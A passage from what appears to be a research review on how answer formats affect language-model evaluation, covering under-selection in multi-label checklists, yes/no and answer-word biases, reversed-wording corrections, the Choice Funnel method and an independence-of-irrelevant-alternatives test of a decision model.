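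The labels used to compute these scores came from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which had itself answered in the itemised format, so a small model could get credit for sharing its format-dependent habits. Two human annotators agreed with DeepSeek-V3's labels slightly more than with each other (0.82 and 0.80, against 0.79, on a measure of agreement about which labels apply). However, the human check covered only 200 texts, and for most of it the annotators started from the model's labels and corrected them.

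### When only one option is right

If a question has a single right answer, an evaluator can ask a yes/no question about each option and choose the option with the highest probability of "yes". Only the ranking of the options matters, so a model's general tendency to say yes doesn't affect the result. Any remaining difference between formats must have another cause.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) uses this method with models that take images as well as text. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had to identify birds in photographs in two versions of a test that differed only in how the options were written. When the right option was shorter than the wrong ones, the model's accuracy rose from 26.6% in the ordinary multiple-choice format to 69.1% with separate yes/no questions. When all the options were short, its accuracy fell from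 61.0% to 51.3% with separate questions. According to the paper, separate questions keep the model from comparing the options' lengths, which had misled it, but also from making useful comparisons between similar answers.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) comes closer to separating the reply rule from the context. It tests Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for the options it receives. When each option had its own yes/no question, sending the questions together instead of in separate calls made no measurable difference. The shift between the two methods was 0.043, compared with 0.047 when the same separate calls were repeated. Adding irrelevant options, up to a total of 128, also had almost no effect on the relative "yes" probabilities.

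Yet picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was less accurate than having Jev choose directly from the same set. So for this model, switching the task from judging to choosing mattered, and seeing the other options made little difference unless it had to choose between them. This result comes from one model built for decisions, while most of the tests above use general-purpose models.

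### Newer models

Few experiments test a current frontier model on the same true-or-false attributes both as a list to select from and as separate yes/no questions. The closest recent experiments either use different questions for each format or require answers other than yes or no.

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) is an example of the first problem. The models it tested averaged 88.2% on questions with several right answers and about 87.5% on true/false questions, and GPT-5 mini did worst on the questions with several answers. But each format had its own set of 32 exam questions. One set may have been harder than the other, so the similar averages are not evidence that format doesn't matter.

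In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models, including GPT-5, score the same description of a business venture from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as the team and the market opportunity. In one condition, each criterion had its own prompt. In the other, a single prompt asked for all ten scores. Each model scored all ten criteria 30 times in each condition.

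Of the 40 average scores (ten for each of four models), 31 differed significantly between the conditions, while chance alone would produce about two. Camuffo and colleagues measure the shift as the average number of points the scores in one condition would have to move to match those in the other. It was often only 2 or 3 points, but it reached 9.6 for GPT-5, 11.2 for GPT-5-mini and 15.3 for GPT-4o. The models shifted on different criteria. "Potential to invest" moved by 14 points for GPT-4o and by less than 1 for GPT-5-mini, so the gap between those two models on that criterion could depend a good deal on the prompt. Reordering the criteria within the joint prompt also moved scores, by up to 12 points, so the joint format doesn't give one stable result to compare with.

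These results come from a single venture description, so they can't show how often such shifts would change a ranking of ventures. There is also no right answer to compare them with, so we don't know which condition, if either, is closer to what a good judge would say.

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of recent models. It asked six models to create a character who was a nurse, an engineer or a CEO in the United States, Brazil, Canada, or England and Wales. Some prompts asked the model to specify one demographic attribute, and others asked for gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation together. The prompts didn't say what the values should be, so the model chose a value for each attribute requested rather than judging a statement true or false. Each model created 15 characters for each combination of place, occupation and prompt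 type.

To compare the characters from the two kinds of prompt, Zheng and colleagues used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If *P* is the distribution of, say, religions when the prompt asks only for religion, *Q* is the distribution when it asks for all four attributes, and *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}.$$

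The measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no value in common. Zheng and colleagues computed it for each combination of place and occupation and then averaged the results, so that opposite shifts could not cancel out.

| Model | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.159 | 0.123 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.009 |
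| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.091 | 0.147 | 0.176 | 0.026 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.009 | 0.110 | 0.172 | 0.065 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.030 | 0.159 | 0.190 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.045 | 0.211 | 0.449 | 0.041 |

Some divergence would appear even if the prompt had no effect, because two samples of 15 characters rarely match exactly. By a standard approximation, this divergence would average about 0.02 for two equally common values and about 0.07 for four. Most of the gender results are therefore hard to tell from noise, while the religion results are well above the noise level in every model. The largest value, 0.449 for Qwen3.7-Max, is less reliable because two providers served that model in proportions that varied between prompts, so part of the difference could come from the provider. The race results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 cover only 5 of the 12 combinations of place and occupation, because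 the others had too few usable answers.

The models had to state the chosen values in a structured note after the text, so asking for more attributes at once might have changed only the notes. Zheng and colleagues removed the notes, extracted the attributes from the prose and found nearly the same divergences, so the characters themselves had changed.

The effect of asking for all four attributes instead of only gender varied by model. The share of women among Gemini 3.5 Flash's characters rose from 48% to 67%, and Qwen3.7-Max's rose from 79% to 86%. Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 100% to 94%, and Claude Sonnet 5's stayed at 100%. An auditor would describe Gemini's characters as balanced only if the prompt asked for gender alone. With either prompt, Gemini is the closest of the six models to an even split, followed by Qwen. The order of the other four changes, but they are only a few percentage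 points apart.

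## Why do models leave true attributes out of a list?

When a model answers a checklist, most of the attributes it names are right, but it usually leaves out some true ones. The cause of this *under-selection* affects how safely an evaluator can treat an unnamed attribute as a "no".

### How many options go missing

Xu and colleagues tested 27 models on *SATA-BENCH*. For the seven small models discussed above, they took the answers from first-token probabilities. The other 20 reasoned step by step and then wrote out their selections. All 20 had a precision above 80%, but the best got only 41.8% of the questions completely right, and 18 chose too few options on average. The figures below are percentages, except for the average count difference.

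| | Precision | Recall | Exact match | Right number chosen | Count difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.5 | 81.2 | 41.8 | 46.1 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 40.5 | 45.5 | −0.04 |
| Grok 3 Think | 83.9 | 86.3 | 39.7 | 44.2 | +0.06 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.6 | 78.8 | 36.5 | 48.0 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.6 | 60.6 | 17.9 | 22.1 | −1.12 |
| Crowd workers | 60.6 | 54.4 | 17.9 | 34.1 | −0.60 |

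Llama 3.1 70B shows the pattern most clearly. Of the 20 models, it ties for the highest precision but has the lowest exact match. An evaluator who counted each option it left out as a "no" would record a "no" for about four in ten of the correct options. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Think have count differences near zero, but only because they choose too many options about as often as too few. They still choose the wrong number of options on more than half of the questions.

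No model in this comparison is newer than April 2025, so 41.8% is not a guide to what current models can do.

The shortfall tends to grow with the number of correct options. In biomedicine, where a question has 5.7 correct options on average, the models chose 1.7 too few. In law, the figures are 5.3 and 1.0, and in news 2.4 and 0.1. Reading comprehension fits less well, with 2.8 correct options and a shortfall of 0.7. Some of the shortfall in biomedicine may come from the labels. The options are 15 very broad subject headings, and a model could reasonably leave out "Organisms" for an article about hospital patients even if the professional indexers included it.

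Some models also select options labelled with particular letters less often. In Gemini 2.5, the least affected model, recall for options labelled M was about 6 points below the model's average. Xu and colleagues can't rule out that the option's position causes this instead of its letter. Either way, the effect can account for only a small part of a shortfall like Llama's.

### Deciding when to stop

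In a list reply, the model has to settle how many attributes to name as well as which ones. It does this by stopping, and a small tendency to stop early is enough to produce a large shortfall. Suppose a model never names a false attribute, but after each name there is a 10% chance that it stops too soon. For an item with *n* true attributes, it names on average

$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{\,n-1}=\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

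of them. With four true attributes, that is 3.4, and the list is complete 73% of the time. With ten, it is 6.5, and the list is complete 39% of the time. The model's precision is perfect in both cases. This is only an illustration, but it has the same features as the *SATA-BENCH* results: high precision, low exact match and a shortfall that grows with the number of true attributes.

A reply can match the right answer exactly only if it contains the right number of options. When o3 chose the right number, it also chose the right set about nine times in ten (41.8 out of 46.1). One possible explanation is that models know which options are right but miscount them. Xu and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt for three of their models, and the results below are averages over those three.

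| Change to the prompt | Exact match | Precision | Count difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 84.6 | −0.25 |
| State the correct number for the question | 54.0 | 83.3 | −0.08 |
| State the average number for the whole benchmark | 27.3 | 76.2 | −0.40 |
| Ask the model to evaluate each option in turn | 30.5 | 86.3 | −0.64 |
| Add five worked examples | 28.4 | 76.6 | −0.42 |

Telling the models how many options were correct raised exact match by 21 points, by far the largest gain. But 46% of the replies were still wrong, even though the models now chose almost the right number of options on average. So miscounting accounts for roughly a third of the original failures, and choosing the wrong options accounts for the rest. The questions on which o3 got the number right without being told were probably easier than the others.

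Counting doesn't fully explain even that third. A model told that four attributes are true has good reason to include a fourth even if it is unsure about it. The number replaces the model's own threshold for including an option, so the model only has to rank the true options above the false ones. The gain therefore shows that the missing options were often ranked next, but not that the model had already judged them true.

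In another test, Xu and colleagues removed the need to decide how many options were correct. They turned a question with three correct and six wrong options into three questions, each with one of the correct options and all six wrong ones, and asked for the single correct answer. They counted the original question as right only if the model got all three new ones right. The score was 45.5%, 12.5 points above the ordinary format. The models could often recognize a correct option when it was the only correct one listed, although they still made at least one mistake on more than half of the original questions.

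Asking the models to evaluate each option in turn made the shortfall worse, which would be surprising if they leave options out because they fail to consider them. But this test has two weaknesses. The new prompt begins with the instruction to "choose the best answer", whereas the ordinary prompt states that more than one answer is correct. The ordinary prompt also already includes an instruction to reason step by step, and in an example that Xu and colleagues print, GPT-4o judges all six options one by one before giving its list. The new instruction may therefore have added little except a hint to be selective.

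### One label at a time

Each time a model was about to write a label in its list, Ma and colleagues recorded the probability it gave each possible label. They used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in three versions: *base* models, trained only to continue text; *instruct* models, trained further to follow instructions; and models that they fine-tuned themselves.

A model that weighed the labels together might give a tweet that is both angry and sad 50% for "anger" and 45% for "sadness". Ma and colleagues found that the larger and fine-tuned models usually put nearly all the probability on one label. Such a model might start with 98% for "anger" and close to zero for "sadness", then give "sadness" nearly 100% once it has written "anger". (These percentages are invented.) The probabilities at the first step are therefore a poor guide to the labels that come later, which helps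 explain why Xu and colleagues found it so hard to read a whole set of answers from the first token.

When a model writes a label, its second most likely choice is a poor predictor of the label it writes next. In a set of tweets with 11 possible emotions, models that went on to write another label skipped the previous second choice between 48% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. In at least 78% of those cases, they never wrote it later either. Leaving it out can be correct, because the second choice may be a close alternative to the first, such as "disgust" for "anger", that is no longer plausible once the model has written the first.

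Scale and fine-tuning make the probabilities more extreme. On the tweets, the top label most often received around 40% in the 8-billion-parameter base model, but usually close to 100% in the 70-billion-parameter instruct and fine-tuned models. Scale also improves the order of the labels. When the instruct models listed the runner-up at all on the moral foundations dataset, the small model listed it immediately about half the time and the large model about 65% of the time.

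But extreme probabilities don't by themselves make a list too short. One of the datasets asks which objects are in a box after a series of moves. A model that always listed the exact contents in the same order would also put 100% on one object at each step. To explain omissions, we need to know what makes a model end the list. Ma and colleagues found that the probabilities before the last label mostly look the same as those before a label that others will follow, so they are almost no help in predicting when the list will end. But these measurements cover only the labels. In the format they used, a model ends the list with a closing bracket instead of a comma, so a tendency to stop early would show up in the probability of that bracket.

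Ma and colleagues also tested whether a model has already chosen its later labels when it writes the first one. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal state. For the 70-billion-parameter instruct model, probes at the first label predicted the model's whole set of labels quite well, with a micro-averaged F1 of 0.86 on Reddit emotions, 0.82 on moral foundations and 0.84 on the tweets. For the labels after the first, F1 fell to 0.44, 0.55 and 0.76 respectively. They conclude that models choose labels one at a time.

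The tweet result makes this less certain. Tweets in that dataset often have several labels, so the probes had more examples of second labels to learn from, and they predicted second labels nearly as well as the full set. The weaker results on the other datasets could partly reflect a lack of examples.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models may stop early because most of the tasks they were trained on had one answer. Ma and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they varied the share of worked examples that had several labels, the share of replies with several labels rose and fell roughly in step. So the length of a model's list depends largely on the examples it is given, and not only on the text it is labelling. Without examples, the length depends on what the model learned in training.

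### Making the model list everything first

If a model commits to one answer too early, changing the order in which it writes might help. Choo and Hong (2026), in *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, tested this on 1,441 comments from users of a clinical decision support system in 166 South Korean hospitals. The models had to choose which of seven domains, such as technology and organization, each comment concerned. In one comment, for example, a user asks for mobile access to a screening list and complains that the hospital's IT team has been uncooperative, so the comment concerns both domains.

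In the standard format, the model first names a dominant domain and then an associated one, or "NONE". Choo and Hong added three kinds of instruction to this prompt. The first pointed out Korean grammatical markers, such as "because of" and "but", that often connect two domains. The second gave abstract patterns, such as "X causes Y". The third told the model to list all the domains before assigning any. They also tried an output format with a required field for all relevant domains, placed before the fields for the dominant and associated ones. The software forced the model to fill in this field, whereas the model could skip an instruction to list the domains.

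The table shows the percentage of comments that received only one domain. Magistral is a small reasoning model from Mistral, and Qwen3 is a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

| Prompt | Magistral | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard format | 96.0 | 54.1 |
| with grammatical markers | 90.1 | 42.1 |
| with abstract patterns | 92.6 | 48.4 |
| with instruction to list first | 83.8 | 25.1 |
| with markers and instruction to list first | 79.8 | 22.6 |
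| with patterns and instruction to list first | 82.8 | 26.9 |
| with all three | 78.0 | 29.7 |
| Required list field | 39.9 | 0.6 |
| Required list field, with markers and instruction to list first | 19.1 | 0.0 |

The required field had a much larger effect than any instruction. Choo and Hong's explanation is that in the standard format, the model has already chosen one domain before it fills the second slot, and "NONE" is an easy way to complete the form. When the list comes first, the model has to identify the relevant domains before ranking them.

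The required field corrected Magistral but overcorrected Qwen3, which gave two or more domains to practically every comment, including one that said only "XAI" (explainable AI) and another that said only "memo field". In a preliminary check of 150 comments, human annotators found a single domain in 16.7% to 41.3% of cases. Magistral's share of single-domain comments falls within that range with the required field, while Qwen3's does so with only the instruction to list first.

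Choo and Hong didn't check whether the domains were right, and there are signs that some of the added ones weren't based on the comments. When the list field was required, 86% of Qwen3's lists and 60% of Magistral's contained exactly two domains. The form has two slots after the list, so the models may have matched that number. The added domains also varied little. With the markers and the instruction to list first, Magistral named "organization" as the second domain for about 93 comments, judging by the reported percentages. Adding the required field raised this to about 760, while the number for "adopter system", which concerns the people who use the technology, stayed at about 150. The hospitals may have had that many organizational problems, but Magistral may also have used "organization" as a default to fill the slot.

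### Models that don't write from left to right

If writing in sequence were the only cause of distorted answers, models that don't write in sequence shouldn't give them. A *diffusion language model* starts with blanks and fills them in any order, using the text on both sides. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) used two families of these models, LLaDA and Dream, to label texts.

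In one design, the prompt contained the document, all the labels and one blank per label for "yes" or "no". The alphabetically first label received a "yes" for 99.4% of the Reddit comments in an emotion dataset and for every one of the Reuters news stories. Kumar attributes this mainly to the long row of blanks, which is unlike the models' training text. With a separate prompt for each label, the macro-averaged F1 for the Reuters stories rose from 10.9 to 38.2 while the micro-averaged score hardly changed, so separate prompts helped mainly with the rarer topics.

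Kumar also had the model reconsider each label in light of its verdicts on all the others. This lowered F1 whether the initial verdicts came from the separate prompts or from the joint one. So putting all the labels in one prompt can distort the answers even if the model doesn't write them in order, and giving a model its other answers doesn't necessarily help.

This only partly tests the explanation based on stopping. Every blank requires a verdict, as in an itemised reply, so the model can't end its list early. The error Kumar found is also too many "yes" answers in one position, rather than too few overall. And Dream's developers built it from a model that wrote from left to right, so it isn't a clean test case.

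Image classifiers are a more direct counterexample because they don't write anything. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) compares methods for adapting a classifier to a new kind of image, in this case clip art. The classifier assigns every label that scores above 0.5. The 500 test images have an average of 1.73 true labels each, but the classifier assigned an average of 0.87 before adaptation. The method that came closest to the true average assigned 1.20 and left 96 images without any label. One method, whose way of handling uncertainty assumes a single label per image, never assigned more than one label to an image.

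Uncertainty alone can cause such a shortfall. Suppose a model gives each of ten attributes a 40% chance of being true, and is right about those chances. About four will be true, but each is more likely to be false than true, so a model that minimizes errors affirms none of them. On *SATA-BENCH*, only about 38% of the options are correct, so a cautious model would tend to choose too few even if it never stopped early. But this caution should also affect answers to separate yes/no questions, and six of the seven small models affirmed more correct options when Xu and colleagues asked about each one separately. For at least those six models, the way of answering must also contribute to the shortfall.

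### Choice Funnel, a possible repair

Xu and colleagues designed Choice Funnel, the round-by-round method described above, to address both which options a model picks and how many. To estimate the model's preference for certain letters, the software shuffles the options among the letters on 10% of the questions. It then divides the probability the model gives each letter by its usual preference for that letter. If the model gives A 50% and B 30%, but usually gives A 40% and B 20%, the corrected scores are 50/40 = 1.25 and 30/20 = 1.5, so the method selects B in that round.

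The process ends when "none of the above" wins a round or when the winning option has a probability above 90%. Correct options split the probability while several remain, so an option gets nearly all of it only when it is the last correct one left. The paper's text describes the 90% rule the other way round in one place, but both this reasoning and the pseudocode support ending the process when the probability is high.

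Choice Funnel scored 2 to 14 points higher in exact match than separate yes/no questions, depending on the model. It also used far less computation, running the model between 4,630 and 6,339 times, or about three to four times per question. The yes/no method took 15,517 runs, one for every option. Reading all the answers from one token took only 1,650 runs but was much less accurate.

Most of the improvement comes from choosing in rounds. For Phi3-7B, exact match was 3.0% with the single first-token reading, 26.0% with rounds but no letter correction, and 29.3% with both. Letter correction without rounds lowered exact match to 1.8%. Replacing "none of the above" with "I don't know" lowered scores by between 1 and 2 points in the three models Xu and colleagues tried, because the models then selected too many options.

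The two stopping rules have very different effects, as these results for the same three models show:

| Model | Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | Exact match | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-7B | "None of the above" only | 77.1 | 85.6 | 29.2 | 9,380 |
| Phi3-7B | Both | 83.3 | 70.2 | 29.3 | 6,339 |
| Llama3-8B | "None of the above" only | 69.2 | 85.8 | 19.5 | 10,212 |
| Llama3-8B | Both | 78.7 | 56.2 | 19.9 | 4,975 |
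| Bloomz-7B | "None of the above" only | 55.6 | 89.6 | 12.2 | 13,758 |
| Bloomz-7B | Both | 66.6 | 54.9 | 20.2 | 5,440 |

When the models could stop only by choosing "none of the above", which explicitly rejects all the remaining options, they rarely stopped too soon and found between 86% and 90% of the correct options. Bloomz-7B hardly stopped at all and selected many wrong options, which lowered its precision. The 90% rule reduces computation and improves precision but brings back much of the under-selection. Xu and colleagues recommend using both rules because the combination has the highest exact match, though the advantage is less than half a point for Phi3-7B and Llama3-8B. For those two models, an evaluator who cares more about missed attributes would do better with "none of the above" alone.

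The 90% rule could be a bigger problem in larger models. Ma and colleagues found that large instruct models often put nearly all the probability on one label at the first step, even when they go on to name others. In those cases, Choice Funnel would stop after one option. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Xu and colleagues tested it only on the seven small models.

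## What errors do separate yes/no questions bring?

When each attribute has its own question, a model can't skip one or stop too early. But its answers may depend on a general preference for "yes" or "no", on the words it has to answer with, or on having no other attributes to compare with. The first two problems also affect itemised replies, but not list prompts, where the model doesn't write "yes" or "no".

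### Do models lean toward "yes" or "no"?

To find out whether models share the human tendency to agree whatever the question, Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question had two possible answers and came in five versions. For one of the English tasks, they were:

- neutral: "What type of sentence is this?", with the answers "Definition" and "Other"
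- yes/no: "Is the sentence defining a term?"
- agreement: "Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term?"
- negated agreement: the same question with "Don't you agree"
- disagreement: the same question with "Do you disagree"

In English, all five models rejected the first option ("Definition" in this task) more often in the yes/no version than in the neutral one. The increase ranged from 31% for Llama 3.3 70B to 203% for Mistral Small 24B. In German and Polish, some models rejected it more often and others less often. Braun concludes that in English the models lean toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

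The counts don't support that conclusion. In the disagreement version, "no" means that the sentence is a definition, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with the number of "Definition" answers in the neutral version. Braun compares it with the number of "Other" answers. Across the English tasks, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version and the other option 479 times. If it had kept to those judgments, it would have answered "no" to 2,915 of the disagreement questions, but it did so only 1,390 times. Braun reports this as a 190% increase because the comparison is with 479 instead of 2,915.

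Combining the agreement and disagreement versions is more informative. A model that sticks to its judgment answers "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so it says "yes" half the time, even if its judgments are wrong. In Braun's English counts, four of the five models leaned toward "yes", which made up 63% of answers for Llama 3.1 8B, 60% for Mistral Small 24B, 64% for Gemma 2 27B and 65% for Llama 3.3 70B. The share for GPT-4o was 49%. With both wordings, all five rejected the first option more often than in the neutral version.

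Answering "no" more often can also improve accuracy. One task asked whether a contract clause capped a party's liability, and half of the clauses did. In the neutral version, Llama 3.1 8B was biased toward the label "Cap", which it chose for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses. In the yes/no version, it said "yes" to 456, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%.

Other studies also disagree about the direction of the bias. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models lean toward "no", and toward negative judgments in general, when they classify the sentiment of texts. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports the opposite for models that grade whether another model's output is correct. These graders accept most correct outputs but also too many wrong ones, and having several graders vote doesn't solve the problem.

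### How to expose a lean

The comparison of agreement with disagreement is an example of *reversed wording*. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, expresses it in two formulas. Write $p_+$ for the probability that a model affirms an attribute when "yes" is the affirming answer, and $p_-$ for the probability that it affirms the same attribute when "no" is. Then

$$b=p_+-p_-,\qquad z=p_++p_--1.$$

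The model's lean toward "yes" or "no" is $b$, which runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). Its judgment with the lean cancelled out is $z$. In an invented example, a model answers "yes" 40% of the time to "Is it true that penguins have teeth?" and "no" 20% of the time to "Is it false that penguins have teeth?" Then $b$ is +0.2 and $z$ is −0.4, so the model leans toward "yes", but on balance its answers go against the claim that penguins have teeth. An evaluator who used only the first question would overestimate the model's support for the claim.

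Another method is to ask about equal numbers of true and false attributes and score the two groups separately. A model that always says "yes" then gets 100% on the true attributes and 0% on the false ones. If most of the attributes are false, a model that tends to say "no" can get a high overall score without knowing which are true.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) used both methods on 29 models. The questions are about what follows from statements with words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if someone might be at the party, is it true that they will probably be there? The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where possible. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models. The lean is the average accuracy where "yes" is right minus the average where "no" is right, on a scale from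 −1 to +1.

| Model | Ordinary question, "yes" right | Ordinary question, "no" right | Reversed question, "yes" right | Reversed question, "no" right | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.8 | 76.2 | −0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 64.8 | 49.1 | 63.6 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 88.7 | 23.9 | 71.0 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 98.0 | 37.2 | 76.1 | −0.20 |
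| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95.3 | 34.9 | 94.2 | 8.7 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7 | 3.0 | 87.8 | 16.0 | +0.84 |

Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to almost every question and still had an overall accuracy of 54.8%. Because overall accuracy can hide this bias, Hasan and colleagues also average each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and report the lower of the two. By that measure, only 9 of the 29 models did better than random guessing.

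The larger models, Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B, had practically no lean on ordinary questions. Their negative scores come entirely from the reversed questions, which asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid". Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to only 10% of these, although "yes" was correct for about 27%. The lean of −0.25 would therefore mislead an evaluator who plans to ask only ordinary questions.

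Reversed questions can also be ambiguous. "Is it not correct that she will be there?" can be a real question or a request for agreement. Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid". It scored 17.5% on questions with "not correct" or "not valid", because it answered "yes" to most of them. "Is it false that" was the clearest of the reversed wordings. Average accuracy across all the models was 58.4% with that wording and 71.0% with "Is it true that".

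Even balanced questions can leave the cause of errors unclear. Sonnet 4.6 did much worse on ordinary questions when "no" was right. It may lean toward "yes", or the false conclusions, some of which are well-known fallacies, may be harder to judge. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) reduces this problem with matched pairs, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and the same question about a trolley. The 12 open models it tested leaned moderately toward "no" across these and three other sets of balanced yes/no questions.

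Bhatt and Ivanova correct the lean by taking each answer's log-probability and subtracting its average over 100 balanced questions. On the attribute questions, this raised the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B from 79.0% to 87.0%. The version trained to follow instructions already scored 86.3% and gained nothing. Corrections kept at least 80% of their benefit in only 10% of transfers between models, 10% between prompts and 22% between datasets. The lean therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and questions, which may be why studies disagree so much about its direction.

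### Do the answer words matter?

Even the choice between "yes" and "true" can affect the result. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 a set of 300 school math problems, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The figures below are the percentages of correct proposed answers it accepted.

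| Instruction | "True or False" | "Yes or No" |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| Solve the problem first, then give a verdict | 80.3 | 80.0 |

All the proposed answers behind these figures were right, so the drop to 49.0% is a drop in recall. Without matching figures for wrong answers, we can't tell whether GPT-3.5 became worse at the task or only more reluctant to say "yes". The models in this experiment often gave a verdict before working out the problem, so they had no solution to base it on. When GPT-3.5 solved the problem first, the answer words no longer mattered.

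The share of right answers that GPT-3.5 accepted also depended on the form of the question. In puzzles about where people had left things, it accepted 16.3% of them when asked questions such as "Is the answer garden?" and 67.0% when the prompt presented the answer as a statement to mark true or false.

GPT-3.5 is out of date, but Huang found that answer words had large effects on some newer models. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some at several reasoning settings, in 1.35 million separate calls. Each model was asked whether it approved of a course of action and, in a fresh context, whether it opposed that action. Huang also changed the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt and replaced the words with letters, numbers or symbols.

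Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to most questions. It said "yes" to only about 5% of them when the prompt mentioned "yes" first (a lean of −0.91) and to about 25% when the prompt mentioned "no" first. About a fifth of its replies contained no readable yes or no, so the exact figures are uncertain. With reasoning, it said "yes" to about 40% of the questions when the prompt mentioned "yes" first (a lean of −0.21).

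Newer models behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward "yes". GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, had almost no lean when it answered with the words "yes" or "no", but when letters stood for the two answers, it had a lean of +0.42 toward whichever letter meant "yes". That lean fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, when Huang reversed the question by rewriting all of it instead of changing "approve" to "oppose".

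Reasoning usually reduced the influence of the answer words, as it had for GPT-3.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still favored one word even at the maximum setting. Models also don't always reason when reasoning is turned on. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 answered 99% of the questions without reasoning first.

In Huang's data, the lean was strongest when a model was close to undecided and vanished when the model clearly favored one side. If this holds for factual attributes, the answer words should have little effect on whether a model says that penguins have feathers, but more effect on its answers about attributes it is unsure of. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found something similar in factual questions, where models tended to say "no" when they lacked the relevant knowledge. An "I don't know" option generally reduced this tendency.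 Step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it, which conflicts with Huang's results. Huang's study used moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answers, so it measures how inconsistent the models are, not how often they are wrong.

### Nothing to compare with

In the test with bird photographs described above, separate questions removed a misleading comparison in one version and a useful one in the other. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, by Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, examines this trade-off in more detail. It tests Jev, a *decision model*, which gives each option a probability without writing any text. The experimenters preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before taking any measurements, and made 299,463 calls to the model. Jev had to choose the one right label for each text. The texts were messages from bank customers, other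 user requests and news stories.

They wanted to know whether Jev satisfies the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. This principle holds if adding an option to a list doesn't change the odds between two options already on it. If A is three times as probable as B, it must still be three times as probable after C joins the list, even though both may lose probability to C. The principle holds automatically if each option $i$ has a fixed strength $v_i$ and the model divides it by the total for the list $S$:

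$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{v_i}{\sum_{j\in S}v_j},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(B\mid S)}=\frac{v_A}{v_B}.$$

Adding an option to Jev's list changes the odds between the options already on it. The experimenters measured the odds between the right label and its strongest rival, using texts for which both were plausible. On the two main sets of texts, adding one option shifted the natural logarithm of these odds by 0.20 to 0.52, depending on the option. A shift of 0.3 would change a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. Even a news topic added to a list of banking labels shifted the logarithm by about 0.2, although it received at most 0.1% of the probability. The odds would have stayed the same if Jev scored each option separately and then scaled the scores to add up to one, so each option's score seems to depend on the rest of the list.

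This dependence can be useful. When the added option was a paraphrase of the wrong label, the average probability of the right label barely fell, from 65.6% to 64.0%. If each option's strength were fixed, it would have fallen to about 49%, because the wrong answer would in effect have counted twice. But when unrelated options lengthened the list from 2 to 255, the log odds shifted by about 1 and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

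Separate yes/no questions nearly removed Jev's dependence on the list but made its choices less accurate. Adding options shifted the logarithm of the ratio between two "yes" probabilities by less than 0.02, but accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower than with the direct choice. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% for the yes/no questions and 84.9% for the direct choice. Ties explain little of the lost accuracy. Even with full credit for every tie that included the right label, the yes/no questions would have scored 78.5% overall, against 85.4% for the direct choice.

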